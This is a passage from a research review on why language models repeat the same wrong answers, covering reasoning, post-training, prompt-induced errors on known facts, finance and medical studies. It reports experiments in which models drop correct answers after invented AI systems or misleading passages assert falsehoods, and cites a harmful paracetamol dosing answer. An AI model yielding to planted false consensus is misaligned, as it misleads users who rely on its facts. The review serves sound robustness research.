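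### What reasoning does to wrong answers

Many models since 2025 write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. It is hard to isolate the effect of reasoning by comparing them with ordinary models, because the two groups also differ in training and often in size. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, avoided this problem by using Qwen3, whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing the weights. He tested the 8- and 32-billion-parameter versions in both modes, along with four other models. Each of these eight setups answered 1,171 problems from five benchmarks eight times, for 74,944 answers in total.

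His main measure, the collision index, is the chance that two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem coincide, which is the λ in the formula for agreeing answers. If n of the eight answers are wrong and n(a) of them give the particular wrong answer a, then

collision = Σ n(a) × (n(a) − 1) / (n × (n − 1))

With six wrong answers, four saying 12 and two saying 15, the index is (4 × 3 + 2 × 1) / (6 × 5), or 0.47. Althoubi averaged it over the problems with at least two wrong answers:

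| Benchmark | Qwen3-8B, reasoning off → on | Qwen3-32B, reasoning off → on |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 → 0.509 | 0.297 → 0.487 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.141 → 0.263 | 0.096 → 0.193 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.218 → 0.253 | 0.163 → 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.650 → 0.771 | 0.609 → 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.601 → 0.748 | 0.590 → 0.771 |

The index rose in all ten comparisons, with a median increase of 0.133. On the mathematics problems, reasoning also cut the number of different answers to between 43% and 65% of what it had been.

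A model makes fewer errors when it reasons, so the averages with and without reasoning cover different problems. On MATH-500, the 8-billion-parameter model gave at least two wrong answers on 117 problems without reasoning, but on only 25 with it. Those 25 may just be the problems with a tempting wrong answer, so Althoubi repeated the comparison on problems where both modes produced at least two errors. Reasoning still raised the index in all nine comparisons that had enough problems, by a median of 0.124.

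The evidence for each benchmark alone is weaker. On these shared problems, only three of the nine 95% intervals listed in the appendix exclude zero. Althoubi reports a probability of about 0.001 that all ten comparisons would point the same way by chance, but this assumes the comparisons are independent, when they come from two sets of weights answering the same problems. He accepts this and relies mainly on both sizes showing the increase on every benchmark. Four separate reasoning and non-reasoning models fit the pattern on MATH-500, but there are some exceptions on the multiple-choice sets.

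He also argues that a preference for certain option positions can't explain the multiple-choice results, since the weights and prompts were the same in both modes. This doesn't quite follow, because a chain of reasoning could strengthen or weaken such a preference. The mathematics problems are better evidence because they have no answer options.

### Why the damage was smaller than expected

A majority vote should help less if wrong answers coincide more often, but it did not correct a noticeably smaller share of errors for reasoning models. On MATH-500, going from one answer to a vote of eight corrected about a quarter of the errors for models with and without reasoning. Accuracy rose by only 1.1 points with reasoning, against 3.5 without it, because the reasoning models already got about 96% right. On the other four benchmarks, voting corrected 16% of errors for the reasoning models and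 9% for the others.

Althoubi explains this by two opposing effects. The vote can fail only on problems where fewer than half the answers are right, and for the two Qwen3 models, reasoning reduced the share of such problems from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. But the vote may well work worse on the problems that remain. When a minority of the answers was right, the vote still picked the right one in 9.8% of cases for reasoning models and 14.4% for the others, though there were too few cases to rule out chance as the cause of the difference.

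Reasoning makes agreement slightly less useful as a measure of confidence. Outside MATH-500, the AUROC of agreement fell from 0.869 to 0.805 with reasoning for the smaller Qwen3 model and from 0.893 to 0.830 for the larger one. Much of this drop may come from MMLU-Pro, where the smaller model's AUROC fell from 0.852 to 0.723. On GPQA-Diamond, the AUROC was nearly the same with and without reasoning.

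Other confidence signals didn't make up for this. Althoubi weighted each vote by signals such as token probability, a probe or the length of the reasoning. He tested 280 combinations of method, model and benchmark, and none beat a plain majority vote after he corrected for the number of tests. The weighted vote chose the same answer as the majority vote in 98.5% of cases, and where it differed it was right 56.3% of the time. A combination of six signals, fitted on MATH-500, was no better than agreement alone at ranking answers on the other benchmarks. He concludes that a good AUROC isn't enough, and that a confidence signal should also have to improve an actual decision.

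He also reports that a signal can reverse its meaning. In the fitted combination for Qwen3-8B, the probability of the answer's tokens had a weight of +0.129 without reasoning and −0.176 with it. His explanation is that the chain of reasoning has already settled the answer, so the probability mostly reflects how firmly it was settled. This is plausible, but the combination also includes agreement and four other signals. The negative weight therefore means that a higher probability went with more errors among answers with similar values on the other signals. It doesn't show that a higher probability goes with more errors when considered alone. The weight also didn't change sign for Qwen3-32B, where it was negative in both modes.

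### Where repeated errors come from

Tan and colleagues suggest that repeated errors come from common misconceptions in the training text or biases from later training, but they tested neither cause. Althoubi's experiment isolates the effect of reasoning, but it can't explain why models that answer without reasoning first also repeat errors.

The obvious explanation for a repeated false claim like "Sydney is the capital of Australia" is that the model copied it from its training text. Kalai and colleagues cite several studies in which models copied falsehoods this way, but they don't analyze the problem formally. They add that post-training makes some misconceptions and conspiracy theories less common, so it can remove repeated errors as well as cause them.

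Accurate training text can also lead to these errors. For *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth*, Wang, Dong and colleagues (2025) invented 20,000 people with birthplaces, universities and employers, and wrote accurate training texts about half of them. They varied how strongly surnames predicted the other facts, from not at all to always. The stronger the link, the worse sequence probability, probes and other methods were at detecting made-up answers. At a strength of 0.9, most of these methods failed. Teaching the models to say "I don't know" about people who weren't in the training texts also worked less well, and models with a billion parameters did no better than ones with 100 million.

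A well-calibrated model would make repeated errors here too. If nine in ten people with a certain surname were born in the same city, the model should give that city a probability of 0.9 for any stranger with the name. That answer will be wrong for about one in ten of them. According to the table of sampling chances, at least 83% of those errors would count as self-consistent at a temperature of 0.5. In Kalai's birthday example, by contrast, no pattern favours any date, so the guesses scatter.

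The evidence from real models is weaker. Wang and colleagues measured how often the names in a SimpleQA question and the names in a model's answer appear in the same Wikipedia articles. In GPT-5 and other models, ten sampled answers agreed more when the names appeared together more often. But the models have probably also read more about such names, so we can't tell whether the agreement comes from a misleading association or from ordinary knowledge.

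*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests the second suggestion, post-training, by directly comparing five open models before and after it on 22,267 factual questions. The researchers counted confident errors, meaning wrong answers whose tokens had an average probability of at least 0.95. The pretrained versions made between 38 and 104 of these, and the chat versions made between 560 and 2,061. The researchers then drew ten more samples for each of the chat versions' confident errors, and 68.4% of the errors came back identical every time. The AUROC of semantic entropy was 0.78 for the pretrained versions and 0.51 for the chat versions.

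They also followed one model, Llama-3.1-8B, through its successive stages of training. The last column is the share of confident answers that were wrong:

| Stage | Confident and right | Confident and wrong | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 6.5% | 0.3% | 4% |
| Imitation of example answers | 13.3% | 1.2% | 8% |
| Preference training (DPO) | 21.3% | 2.8% | 12% |
| Reinforcement learning on checkable answers | 24.6% | 3.8% | 13% |

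Most of the newly confident answers were right, but the number of confident wrong answers grew at a faster rate, so a confident answer became less likely to be right at each stage.

Huang and colleagues attribute these confident errors to the DPO loss, which keeps falling however wide the gap between preferred and rejected answers grows. They tested this by capping the gap. After eight passes over the training data, a Mistral model made 2,409 confident errors without the cap and 1,559 with it. After one pass, the counts were 1,630 and 1,591. The cap therefore prevents damage from prolonged training, but an unlimited gap can't explain most of the errors present after the first pass.

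The exact numbers should be treated with caution because the main results show accuracy falling after post-training in all five models, while the breakdown by question set shows it rising. Confident errors multiplied in both. This study also conflicts with the earlier finding that post-trained Qwen3 models were better calibrated than their pretrained versions, since Qwen3-8B's ECE rose here from 0.042 to 0.400. The two findings rest on different questions and different ways of measuring confidence, and it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict.

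These experiments suggest that the training text largely determines which wrong answer a model favours, while post-training and reasoning make it give that answer more regularly. If so, post-training could produce more self-consistent errors without adding any false beliefs. Part of the change may only be in the scale of the model's probabilities, since Kadavath and colleagues could largely correct one RLHF model's calibration by adjusting a single temperature.

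Reasoning doesn't make every model's answers more uniform, though. The pretrained models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested became underconfident when they reasoned about mathematics, because their sampled answers often differed. Post-trained models were also underconfident on the school math problems, but they were overconfident on harder ones.

A medical study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026), also suggests that the tendency is a property of a model as a whole. Models that applied medical concepts more consistently across related prompts were more prone to known medical mistakes, after adjusting for their general medical knowledge. Within a single model, how consistently it applied a concept didn't predict where it would make mistakes. Consistency might therefore help someone choose between models, but not decide which of a model's answers to trust.

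### New samples of the same wording

Tan's and Althoubi's experiments both sample answers repeatedly without changing the wording of the question. Tan's definition therefore counts an error as self-consistent even if the model would answer a paraphrase correctly.

There is some reason to expect this in chat models. *Mapping from Meaning* (2025) compared Llama 2 before and after RLHF, and measured how much of the total variation in the answers came from differences between paraphrases. That share was larger in the chat version. Post-training may therefore make a model's answers to any one wording of a question more consistent, even though they still differ between wordings.

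Tan's counts of self-consistent errors set an upper limit on how many errors persist across paraphrases, because an error repeated in every sample of every wording is also repeated in every sample of the original. To find out how many of these errors do persist, one could write ten checked paraphrases of each question that produced one and sample 15 answers to each paraphrase. The same test on unanimous right answers would show how many of those change. If 60% of the errors changed but only 5% of the right answers did, a few paraphrases would be well worth the extra computation. If both changed equally often, paraphrasing would not help identify which unanimous answers are wrong.

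## Known facts answered wrongly when the surrounding text changes

The self-consistent errors in Tan's study were present from the first answer. But a model can also answer a question correctly every time and then get it wrong when only the surrounding text changes. One group of researchers produced such errors with harmless instructions unrelated to the fact. Another group used false answers and distracting statements, which turned many more right answers into wrong ones.

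### Testing whether a model knows a fact

A model may give a confident wrong answer because it has learned something false. To study errors with a different cause, Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Me, I'm Wrong*, used only facts that the model had already answered correctly. Simhi, Gekhman and colleagues (2025), in *HACK*, extended the work with more prompts. Both studies tested small open models from 2024 (Mistral 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2) on TriviaQA and Natural Questions.

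To test whether a fact was known to a model, the researchers gave the model three solved examples and then the question. They collected six answers, one greedy and five sampled at a temperature of 0.5, and compared each with the answer key. A fact counted as known if all six answers matched the key, and as unknown if none did. Fewer than 6% of the questions fell in between, and they left these out. For each model, about two thirds of the TriviaQA answers and about a third of those in Natural Questions counted as known.

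They then put new text and one solved example, in that order, before the known questions. Some prompts imitated ordinary users, such as a child asking for help with a big school project. Some asked for accurate answers, and others had the voice of a persona, such as a nervous grandmother. Another prompt described two students, Alice and Bob, taking a hard test that they only needed to pass. Bob, the weaker student, was to answer the questions. This prompt also contained a few deliberate spelling mistakes.

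These are the shares of known facts that the models then got wrong, with the range over the four kinds of prompt:

| Model | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 3.7–4.2% | 7.1–9.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4.9–6.2% | 10.6–13.9% |
| Mistral 7B | 4.9–6.4% | 9.2–12.5% |

Llama correctly named the polar bear as Greenland's national animal, but when instructed to be "truthful and meticulously accurate", it named the Arctic fox.

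Role-playing can't explain most of these errors. When the model answers as Bob, one could defend a wrong answer as a plausible continuation of a story about a weak student. But the instructions to be accurate caused nearly as many errors as the story did.

Different models seldom failed on the same facts. Among facts that two models both knew and at least one got wrong, both were wrong on only 9% to 16%. A second model would therefore catch most of these errors, as Tan's verifier caught many of the self-consistent ones.

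### How certain the wrong answers were

Simhi and colleagues measured certainty in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the next most likely token's, and semantic entropy over ten sampled answers, where low entropy means high certainty. For each measure, they chose the certainty threshold that minimized the combined number of wrong answers above it and right answers below it.

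Here is an invented example with 100 wrong answers and 100 right ones:

| Threshold | Wrong answers above | Right answers below | Misfits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| 0.5 | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| 0.8 | 10 | 40 | 50 |

The rule sets the threshold at 0.5, so 20% of the wrong answers count as certain. With a more realistic mix of 100 wrong answers and 1,900 right ones, the same percentages would give 305 misfits at 0.5 but only 140 at 0.3. The threshold would then fall to 0.3, and 45% of the wrong answers would count as certain. The researchers used equal numbers of right and wrong answers to avoid inflating their result this way.

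Between 9% and 43% of errors on known facts were above the threshold on average over the realistic prompts, depending on the model, question set and measure. The range was 10% to 40% in the earlier paper, which used only the child's prompt and the story of Alice and Bob.

These percentages are shares of the errors, so they don't measure how often a user would see a wrong answer given with certainty. If a prompt causes errors on 10% of known facts and the model is certain in 30% of those errors, it gives a wrong answer with certainty on 3% of the facts it knows.

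The threshold for calling an answer "certain" can also be lower than the word suggests. For Mistral on TriviaQA with the child's prompt, it was a probability of 0.5, and about 20% of the errors exceeded it. The chat version is more worrying, because about 20% of its errors had a probability of 0.9 or more. This agrees with the evidence that post-training makes confident errors more common.

When the confidences of right and wrong answers overlap, some errors will fall above any useful threshold. To show that these high-certainty errors were more than noise, Simhi and colleagues checked whether the same ones recurred under different prompts. On Natural Questions, with certainty measured by probability, the high-certainty errors under two prompts overlapped by 26% to 41%, compared with 5% to 14% for randomly chosen errors. So high-certainty errors tend to recur on particular facts, though most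 still differ from prompt to prompt.

### What catches these errors

A common way to reduce false answers is to have the model decline when its confidence is low. Simhi and colleagues tried this with three measures of confidence, and with each one the model still gave many of the wrong answers it was certain of. This is largely expected, because these errors are defined by high certainty. Semantic entropy had to miss Tan's self-consistent errors for a similar reason. Raising the threshold would stop more of these errors, but the model would also withhold more right answers.

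*HACK* compares other remedies by the share of high-certainty errors that each one catches. Prompting the model to reflect on its answer did worst, and methods that rely on confidence did next worst. Probes on the model's activations did better, and they caught high-certainty errors almost as well as other errors. The best was a probe trained with extra examples of high-certainty errors, but it beat the existing methods by only 1 to 5 percentage points.

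The probes' success suggests that the activations contain signs of error that don't show up in the output probabilities. But the training examples came from the same question sets and kinds of prompt as the test examples, and probes often do worse on data unlike their training data.

### How much depends on the test of knowledge

Six right answers out of six sounds strict, but five of them came from sampling at a temperature of 0.5, which makes unanimous answers more likely, as it did for Tan's errors. With two possible answers that differ in a single token, the chances are:

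| Probability of the right answer at T = 1 | In each sample at T = 0.5 | All six answers right |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.7 | 0.84 | 43% |
| 0.8 | 0.94 | 74% |
| 0.9 | 0.99 | 94% |

A model that gets a question wrong three times in ten at the ordinary temperature therefore has a 43% chance of being counted as knowing the answer. If a new prompt then leads it to answer that question wrongly, the error is less puzzling than it would be for a fact the model never gets wrong.

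The temperature seems to matter little in practice. Simhi and colleagues repeated the test on 1,000 TriviaQA questions in eight versions, varying the temperature, the number and length of the answers, and the solved examples. On average, two versions sorted 92% to 94% of the questions the same way, except that the version without solved examples agreed with the others on only about 80%.

However, a disagreement of 6% to 8% is as large as the effect itself, since harmless prompts caused errors on about 4% to 6% of known TriviaQA facts. Some of those facts might not have counted as known in a slightly different version of the test. The new prompts also had one solved example, while the knowledge test had three, so part of the effect may come from having fewer examples rather than from the added text.

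The marking may also inflate the error rates of 4% to 14%, because an answer had to match the key exactly. For the analysis of certainty, the researchers discarded 10% to 45% of the apparent errors because they might have been synonyms or other acceptable answers, but the error rates still include them. However, a manual check of 40 errors found only one correct answer, so most of the errors are probably genuine.

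The researchers also checked the labels by steering, which shifts a model's activations in the direction that separates its right answers from its wrong ones. Steering adds no facts, so it should help only if the model already has the right answer somewhere. It corrected 7% to 23% of the errors on known facts and 2% to 7% of those on unknown ones. This confirms that the two groups differ, but steering left at least three quarters of the errors on "known" facts uncorrected.

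For a user, what the model did matters more than whether it "knew" these facts. It gave the right answer six times in a row after one introduction and a wrong answer, sometimes with high confidence, after another. A second prompt revealed the problem, which neither agreement nor confidence under a single prompt had shown. This makes the errors easier to find than a firm misconception such as "Sydney".

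### When other answers contradict the right one

In a pilot study for *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) collected 995 questions that Qwen3-30B, an open model from 2025, had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They then told the model that it was taking part in a group task and that other AI systems had already answered. The researchers had invented these systems and gave them all the same plausible wrong answer. The model's accuracy on these questions fell from 100% to 33.8%.

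One question was which Brazilian was vice-president of the International Mathematical Union in 2012. The model always answered Marcelo Viana when given the question alone, but it switched to Jacob Palis when the invented systems agreed on that name.

Accuracy fell less in the main experiments. With a single misleading statement or document, the same model was still right about 71% to 85% of the time. When all the other systems gave the same wrong answer, its accuracy was 62% on facts the researchers expected to be fragile and 81% on facts they expected to be robust. The paper doesn't explain why accuracy was so much lower in the pilot, which also used unanimous wrong answers. Until someone does, 33.8% is better read as an extreme case than as the typical effect.

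When five systems gave the wrong answer and one gave the right one, the model did markedly better than when all of them were wrong. Asch's conformity experiments found the same in people, who resist a mistaken majority more easily if one other person dissents.

### A score built from related facts

Xu and colleagues suspected that a fact is fragile if the model has memorized it but has learned little about related facts. They collected 2,000 facts and had DeepSeek-V3.2 write questions about each right answer, such as where a place is or what a person did. After automatic checks and a vote by three experts, about eight of these "neighbour" questions remained per fact. Most were yes-or-no questions, and the rest were multiple choice.

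The score, which they call neighbour-consistency belief, is the model's accuracy on the fact times the geometric mean of its accuracies a(1) to a(m) on the m neighbours:

score = accuracy on the fact × (a(1) × a(2) × … × a(m))^(1/m)

Suppose a model is always right about the fact and is right in 0.9, 0.8, 0.2 and 0.5 of its samples on four neighbours. The score is the geometric mean of those four numbers, which is the fourth root of their product (0.072), or about 0.52. Their ordinary average is 0.6. Low values reduce a geometric mean more than an ordinary average, and the score would be 0 if the model never got the third neighbour right. A score of 0.52 is poor, because on yes-or-no questions a model that picked at random in each sample would score about 0.5.

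The model was asked which city in Waldo County, Maine, a certain railroad ran from. It answered Belfast in every sample, but when asked the related question of whether Belfast is in Waldo County, it said no. After a passage that placed another stop, Burnham Junction, in that county, it changed its answer to the original question to Burnham Junction.

For the main test, the researchers used only facts that each model had answered correctly in all 30 samples. They compared the 35% with the highest scores and the 35% with the lowest, after adding one misleading item. The item was either a statement by another AI system or a document from a named source. These are the drops in accuracy, in percent:

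| Model | Facts per group | AI system's statement: high scores / low scores | Document: high scores / low scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 233 | 16.0 / 25.7 | 12.8 / 20.5 |
| Qwen3-30B | 250 | 17.6 / 28.8 | 14.6 / 24.3 |
| Qwen3-30B Thinking | 161 | 11.3 / 22.6 | 12.3 / 22.1 |
| OLMo 2 32B | 215 | 18.7 / 28.3 | 11.8 / 19.3 |

All these facts would appear equally certain under repeated sampling, but the models lost roughly one and a half to two times as much accuracy on the low-scoring facts as on the high-scoring ones. The gap appears in every model and in both tests, so it is unlikely to be chance. The paper also compares the top and bottom 5%, but those groups have only 27 to 36 facts each. The score is still a rough guide, since the models lost 11% to 19% of their accuracy even on the high-scoring facts.

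It isn't clear that the links between facts protect them. DeepSeek-V3 rated how widely known each fact was from 1 to 10, and the median was about 7 for high-scoring facts and about 4 for low-scoring ones. The high-scoring facts were also easier. A model has probably read a famous fact many times, which could make the fact robust and its neighbours easy without either causing the other. Comparing high-scoring and low-scoring facts that are equally famous would help to separate the two explanations.

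Reasoning step by step before answering often increased the drop, for example from 25.7% to 31.6% for Qwen2.5's low scorers after an AI system's statement. Asking the model to reconsider its answer in a second turn usually helped, and reduced the drop for Qwen3-30B's low scorers from 28.8% to 16.0%. Larger models weren't clearly better protected, since the gap between high and low scorers showed no trend with size among Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters.

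### Training an answer to resist its context

Xu and colleagues also tried to make new knowledge more robust. They took 100 facts that Qwen2.5-32B had failed to answer correctly and taught it the answers with thousands of paraphrased questions and answers. They then made two copies of the trained model. The first copy, the teacher, stayed fixed and saw only the question x. The second, the student, saw the question after some other text c, which was either a passage on a related topic or unrelated web text. Training reduced

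loss = average over texts c of KL(P(answer | x) from the teacher ‖ P(answer | c, x) from the student)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far apart two probability distributions are and is 0 when they are identical. The student therefore learned to answer as if the extra text weren't there. These are its accuracies on the 100 facts, in percent, next to those of the two simpler methods:

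| Training | Question alone | Average under misleading text |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrased questions and answers | 92.4 | 30.9 |
| Questions and answers with supporting detail | 85.4 | 33.4 |
| Teacher and student | 93.0 | 60.6 |

The paper reports a reduction of about 30% in brittleness, which seems to refer to the 27-point difference between 60.6 and 33.4. The gain is large, but the student was also trained on questions with extra text in front of them, as in the test, and the other two models apparently were not.

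This loss does not depend on whether the answer is true. If the teacher had learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the student would learn to keep giving that answer regardless of the text before the question. The paper's ethics statement acknowledges that the method could make false information harder to correct.

### When giving way is reasonable

The experiments treat every change from a right answer to a wrong one as a failure, but someone who hears several informed people disagree with them has a reason to reconsider. Suppose there are two possible answers, and n independent advisers, each right with probability r, all name the rival. By Bayes' theorem,

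odds after = odds before × ((1 − r)/r)^n

If a model is 95% confident that the answer is Marcelo Viana, its odds are 19 to 1. If its advisers are right 80% of the time, each one who disagrees should divide those odds by 4. The model's confidence should then fall to 83% after one adviser, 54% after two and 23% after three. A model that changes its answer after the third is reasoning well, even if the advisers are wrong. This calculation assumes that the advisers err independently, so five copies of one model that share a misconception should lower confidence little more than one copy would.

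Two details weaken this defence. The pilot's prompt asked for the model's own best answer based on its training, so a model could have taken the task as a request to ignore the others. In some tests, the added statements were true but irrelevant to the question. One question asked which queen co-founded a hospital in Hawaii with King Kamehameha IV. The model answered "Emma", but switched to "Victoria" when the prompt mentioned that Queen Victoria had reigned over the United Kingdom. That fact is no evidence against Emma, so the model was wrong to change its answer.

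The same objection hardly touches Simhi's results, because a child's request for help contains no evidence about Greenland's national animal.

Kim, Kim and Thorne (2025), in *From Evidence to Belief*, checked whether confidence responds to evidence in the way Bayes' theorem requires. They put different passages before science questions from SciQ and recorded the confidence that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o stated. Both models are now old, so the numbers are mainly of historical interest:

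| Passage before the question | GPT-3.5: confidence / accuracy | GPT-4o: confidence / accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.67 | 0.93 / 0.73 |
| Supports the right answer | 0.94 / 0.84 | 0.99 / 0.92 |
| Contradicts the right answer | 0.83 / 0.57 | 0.88 / 0.68 |
| Concerns a different question | 0.71 / 0.53 | 0.86 / 0.70 |

Adding an unrelated passage lowered GPT-3.5's confidence by 0.14, though it should have had no effect. Adding a passage that contradicted the right answer lowered confidence by only 0.02, while accuracy fell by 10 points. On school mathematics, a false worked solution raised GPT-3.5's average confidence from 0.74 to 0.93, while accuracy fell from 8% to 2%.

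These figures don't quite show how belief in one answer changes, because the models stated their confidence in whatever answer they gave. A model misled by a passage could reasonably be confident in its new answer. Still, the stated confidence would give a user little warning that the passage had misled the model.

### Using the score on an unchecked answer

Xu's score can't be used to verify an answer that nobody has checked, because computing it requires the right answers to the question and all its neighbours. The neighbours are also built from the right answer. If they were built from the model's own answer, a false answer could score well. For example, if a model said that Sydney is the capital of Australia, the neighbouring questions might be whether Sydney is in New South Wales and whether it hosted the 2000 Olympics. The model can get both right and still be wrong about the capital.

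Contradictions between related answers are more useful because, like disagreement between paraphrases, they show that at least one answer is wrong, even without an answer key. But in the Belfast case the original answer was right and the related one was wrong, so a contradiction shows only that the answers need checking. Xu and colleagues didn't test how often such contradictions would expose a wrong answer.

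Their stress tests also included only facts that the models had right, so they measure how well right answers resist pressure. To learn whether resistance is a sign of being right, one would need to apply the same pressure to wrong answers that a model repeats in every sample, with the invented systems now giving the right answer. Suppose 83% of the answers a model repeats in every sample are right, and 80% of those right answers survive the pressure. If only 40% of the wrong ones survive, a surviving answer is right about 91% of the time. If 80% of the wrong ones survive as well, the figure stays at 83%, and an answer that survives is no more likely to be right than it was before the test.

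## Consistent wrong answers in recent models, and how to estimate their share

*When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (Zhang, Gondara and Novikova, 2026) measured how often two recent models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, give the same wrong answer to several versions of a finance question. All three researchers work at the asset manager Vanguard.

They drew 200 questions from each of four sets. Two sets came from levels 1 and 2 of the Chartered Financial Analyst (CFA) exam and one from the exam for Chartered Market Technicians (CMT), all multiple choice. In the fourth, FinQA, the answers are numbers calculated from financial tables. A language model then wrote three variants of each question for each of up to ten kinds of change, and another model checked them. The changes included paraphrasing the question, translating it, negating it, shuffling the options and adding irrelevant text.

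Each observation combines the answer to an original question with the answers to three variants of one kind. For multiple choice, the consistency score of these n = 4 answers is

consistency = 1 − H / ln n

where H is the entropy of the answers. Four matching answers score 1, three matching answers and one other score 0.59, and two pairs score 0.5. The researchers called an observation consistent if it scored at least 0.8, so on multiple-choice questions all four answers had to match.

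| | Right | Wrong | Total | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistent | 19,579 | 1,213 | 20,792 | 5.8% |
| Inconsistent | 1,577 | 801 | 2,378 | 33.7% |
| All | 21,156 | 2,014 | 23,170 | 8.7% |

Inconsistent answers were nearly six times as likely to be wrong, so consistency was informative. Yet 1,213 of the 2,014 errors, or 60%, were consistent. Both are possible because about 90% of all observations were consistent, and a low error rate in a very large group can produce more errors than a high rate in a small one:

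0.897 × 5.8% = 5.2% of all observations, against 0.103 × 33.7% = 3.5%

If consistency were unrelated to correctness, about 90% of the errors would have been consistent too. Keeping only the consistent answers cuts the error rate by a third, from 8.7% to 5.8%, but it discards 1,577 right answers along with 801 wrong ones.

The share differed between the four sets:

| Questions | Errors | Consistent errors | Share of errors that were consistent |
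|---|---|---|---|
| CFA level 1 | 515 | 248 | 48% |
| CFA level 2 | 542 | 317 | 58% |
| CMT | 630 | 377 | 60% |
| FinQA | 327 | 271 | 83% |

FinQA may not be comparable with the rest, because the entropy formula is only the default for multiple choice.

### Paraphrases and stricter thresholds

Under paraphrase alone, consistent errors made up 5.3% of GPT-5.5's observations and 6.4% of Claude Opus 4.5's. Zhang and colleagues don't give the total number of errors for each kind of variation, so we can't calculate what share of errors were consistent under paraphrase. When they repeated the original questions with different instructions for reasoning, the figures were 4.9% and 5.0%. If paraphrasing exposed many errors that repetition missed, it should have left fewer consistent errors, but it left slightly more.

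Of the 165 consistent errors under paraphrase, 113 (68.5%) were the same wrong answer in every variant. Across all ten kinds of variation, the figure was 942 of 1,213 (77.7%). Zhang and colleagues take this as evidence that the models have stable preferences for particular wrong answers.

However, the percentages probably reflect the format of the questions. A consistent error on a multiple-choice question is, by definition, four identical answers. The three multiple-choice sets have 248 + 317 + 377 = 942 consistent errors, which is exactly the number of identical ones, and the remaining 271 match FinQA's total. Every consistent multiple-choice error seems to have counted as identical and none of FinQA's did, perhaps because the same number can be written in different forms. If so, the 68.5% is just the share of multiple-choice questions among the consistent errors under paraphrase.

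When the researchers raised the threshold from 0.5 to 1, consistent errors fell only from 7.2% to 5.05% of all observations, with hardly any change above 0.6. The scoring also explains much of this result. Four answers can't produce a score between 0.59 and 1, so on multiple-choice questions every threshold from 0.6 upwards selects the same observations. The researchers conclude that a stricter threshold doesn't remove these errors, but a stricter test would need more variants, since a model that repeats an error across three rewordings might not repeat it across twenty.

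The 23,170 observations come from at most 800 questions, or about 29 per question. One question that a model gets wrong can therefore add many consistent errors to the count. The significance tests treat the observations as independent, so the results are less certain than the tests suggest.

Some of the variations aren't paraphrases at all. Negating a question changes the right answer, so a model that keeps its answer has probably missed the negation. Negation also explains a discrepancy in the paper. The introduction puts the rate of consistent errors between 0.2% and 9.7% for nine of the ten kinds of variation, while the results section gives 3.5% to 9.7%. The appendix has 0.24% for Claude Opus 4.5 under negation and at least 3.49% everywhere else. (The paper also describes errors as 2.03 times as likely to be consistent as inconsistent, but its counts give 1.5.)

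### Other subjects and other models

Ding's data on graduate-level science questions allow the same calculation. Here "consistent" means that at least 80% of repeated samples agreed:

| Model and questions | Consistent | Wrong among the consistent | Share of errors that were consistent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, finance | 90% | 5.8% | 60% |
| GPT-4.1, science | 77% | 48% | about 71% |
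| Claude Opus 4.7, science | 88% | 36% | about 75% |

The 48% for GPT-4.1 has a 95% interval of 40% to 56%. For the Claude models, Ding used only 48 questions with ten samples each, so those figures are rougher. Claude Sonnet 4.6, from a smaller tier than Opus, was wrong in 20% of its high-agreement answers.

*From Denoising Dynamics to Endpoint Uncertainty in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports a much lower share for diffusion language models, which refine a whole passage over several steps instead of writing one token after another. Only 13.4% of their errors were stable wrong answers, compared with 60% in the financial study, but those answers made up 4.9% of the full sample, close to the 5.2% in finance. The shares of errors differ so much because the diffusion models made many more errors of other kinds and were wrong on about 37% of the sample. A low share of consistent errors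 can therefore just mean that a model is often inconsistent and wrong. Repeating the question more often wouldn't have helped much here either, since 98.7% of the stable wrong answers were the same in all 20 runs.

Consistent errors can be dangerous in medicine. *Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on 230 questions about paracetamol and ibuprofen, asking each question five times in the same words. The possible answers were "yes", "no" and, for questions that lacked necessary information, "ambiguous". In one case GPT-4o-mini approved taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. The total was within the daily limit of 4,000 mg, but each dose was twice the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg.

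The most consistent model, GPT-5.6-terra, gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs on average, but that answer was right on only 54.8% of the questions. Always answering "no" would have scored 49.6%.

These two averages are enough to calculate a minimum for the model's unanimous errors. If the five answers to a question weren't all the same, its consistency is at most 0.8, which is at least 0.2 below 1. The average was 0.064 below 1, so at most 0.064/0.2 = 32% of the questions had mixed answers. The model got 45.2% of the questions wrong. Even if that included every question with mixed answers, the model gave the same wrong answer all five times on at least 13% of all questions. That is at least 19% of its unanimous answers, compared with 5.8% of the consistent ones in finance.

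Difficulty accounts for some of these differences. *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026) studied agents, which are models that carry out a task through a series of actions. On easy tasks, most models did better when they took similar actions every time. On hard tasks, 61 combinations of task and model were consistent, and 52 of them were marked wrong. About 70% of those marked wrong were genuine errors, so around 60% of the consistent combinations were actually wrong.

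A more consistent model is not necessarily more accurate. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports a correlation of −0.51 between accuracy and consistency among smaller models answering paraphrased benchmark questions. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) treats the two as independent in clinical questions, and warns that a model may repeat the same misdiagnosis however a doctor phrases the question.

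### When a second model makes the same error

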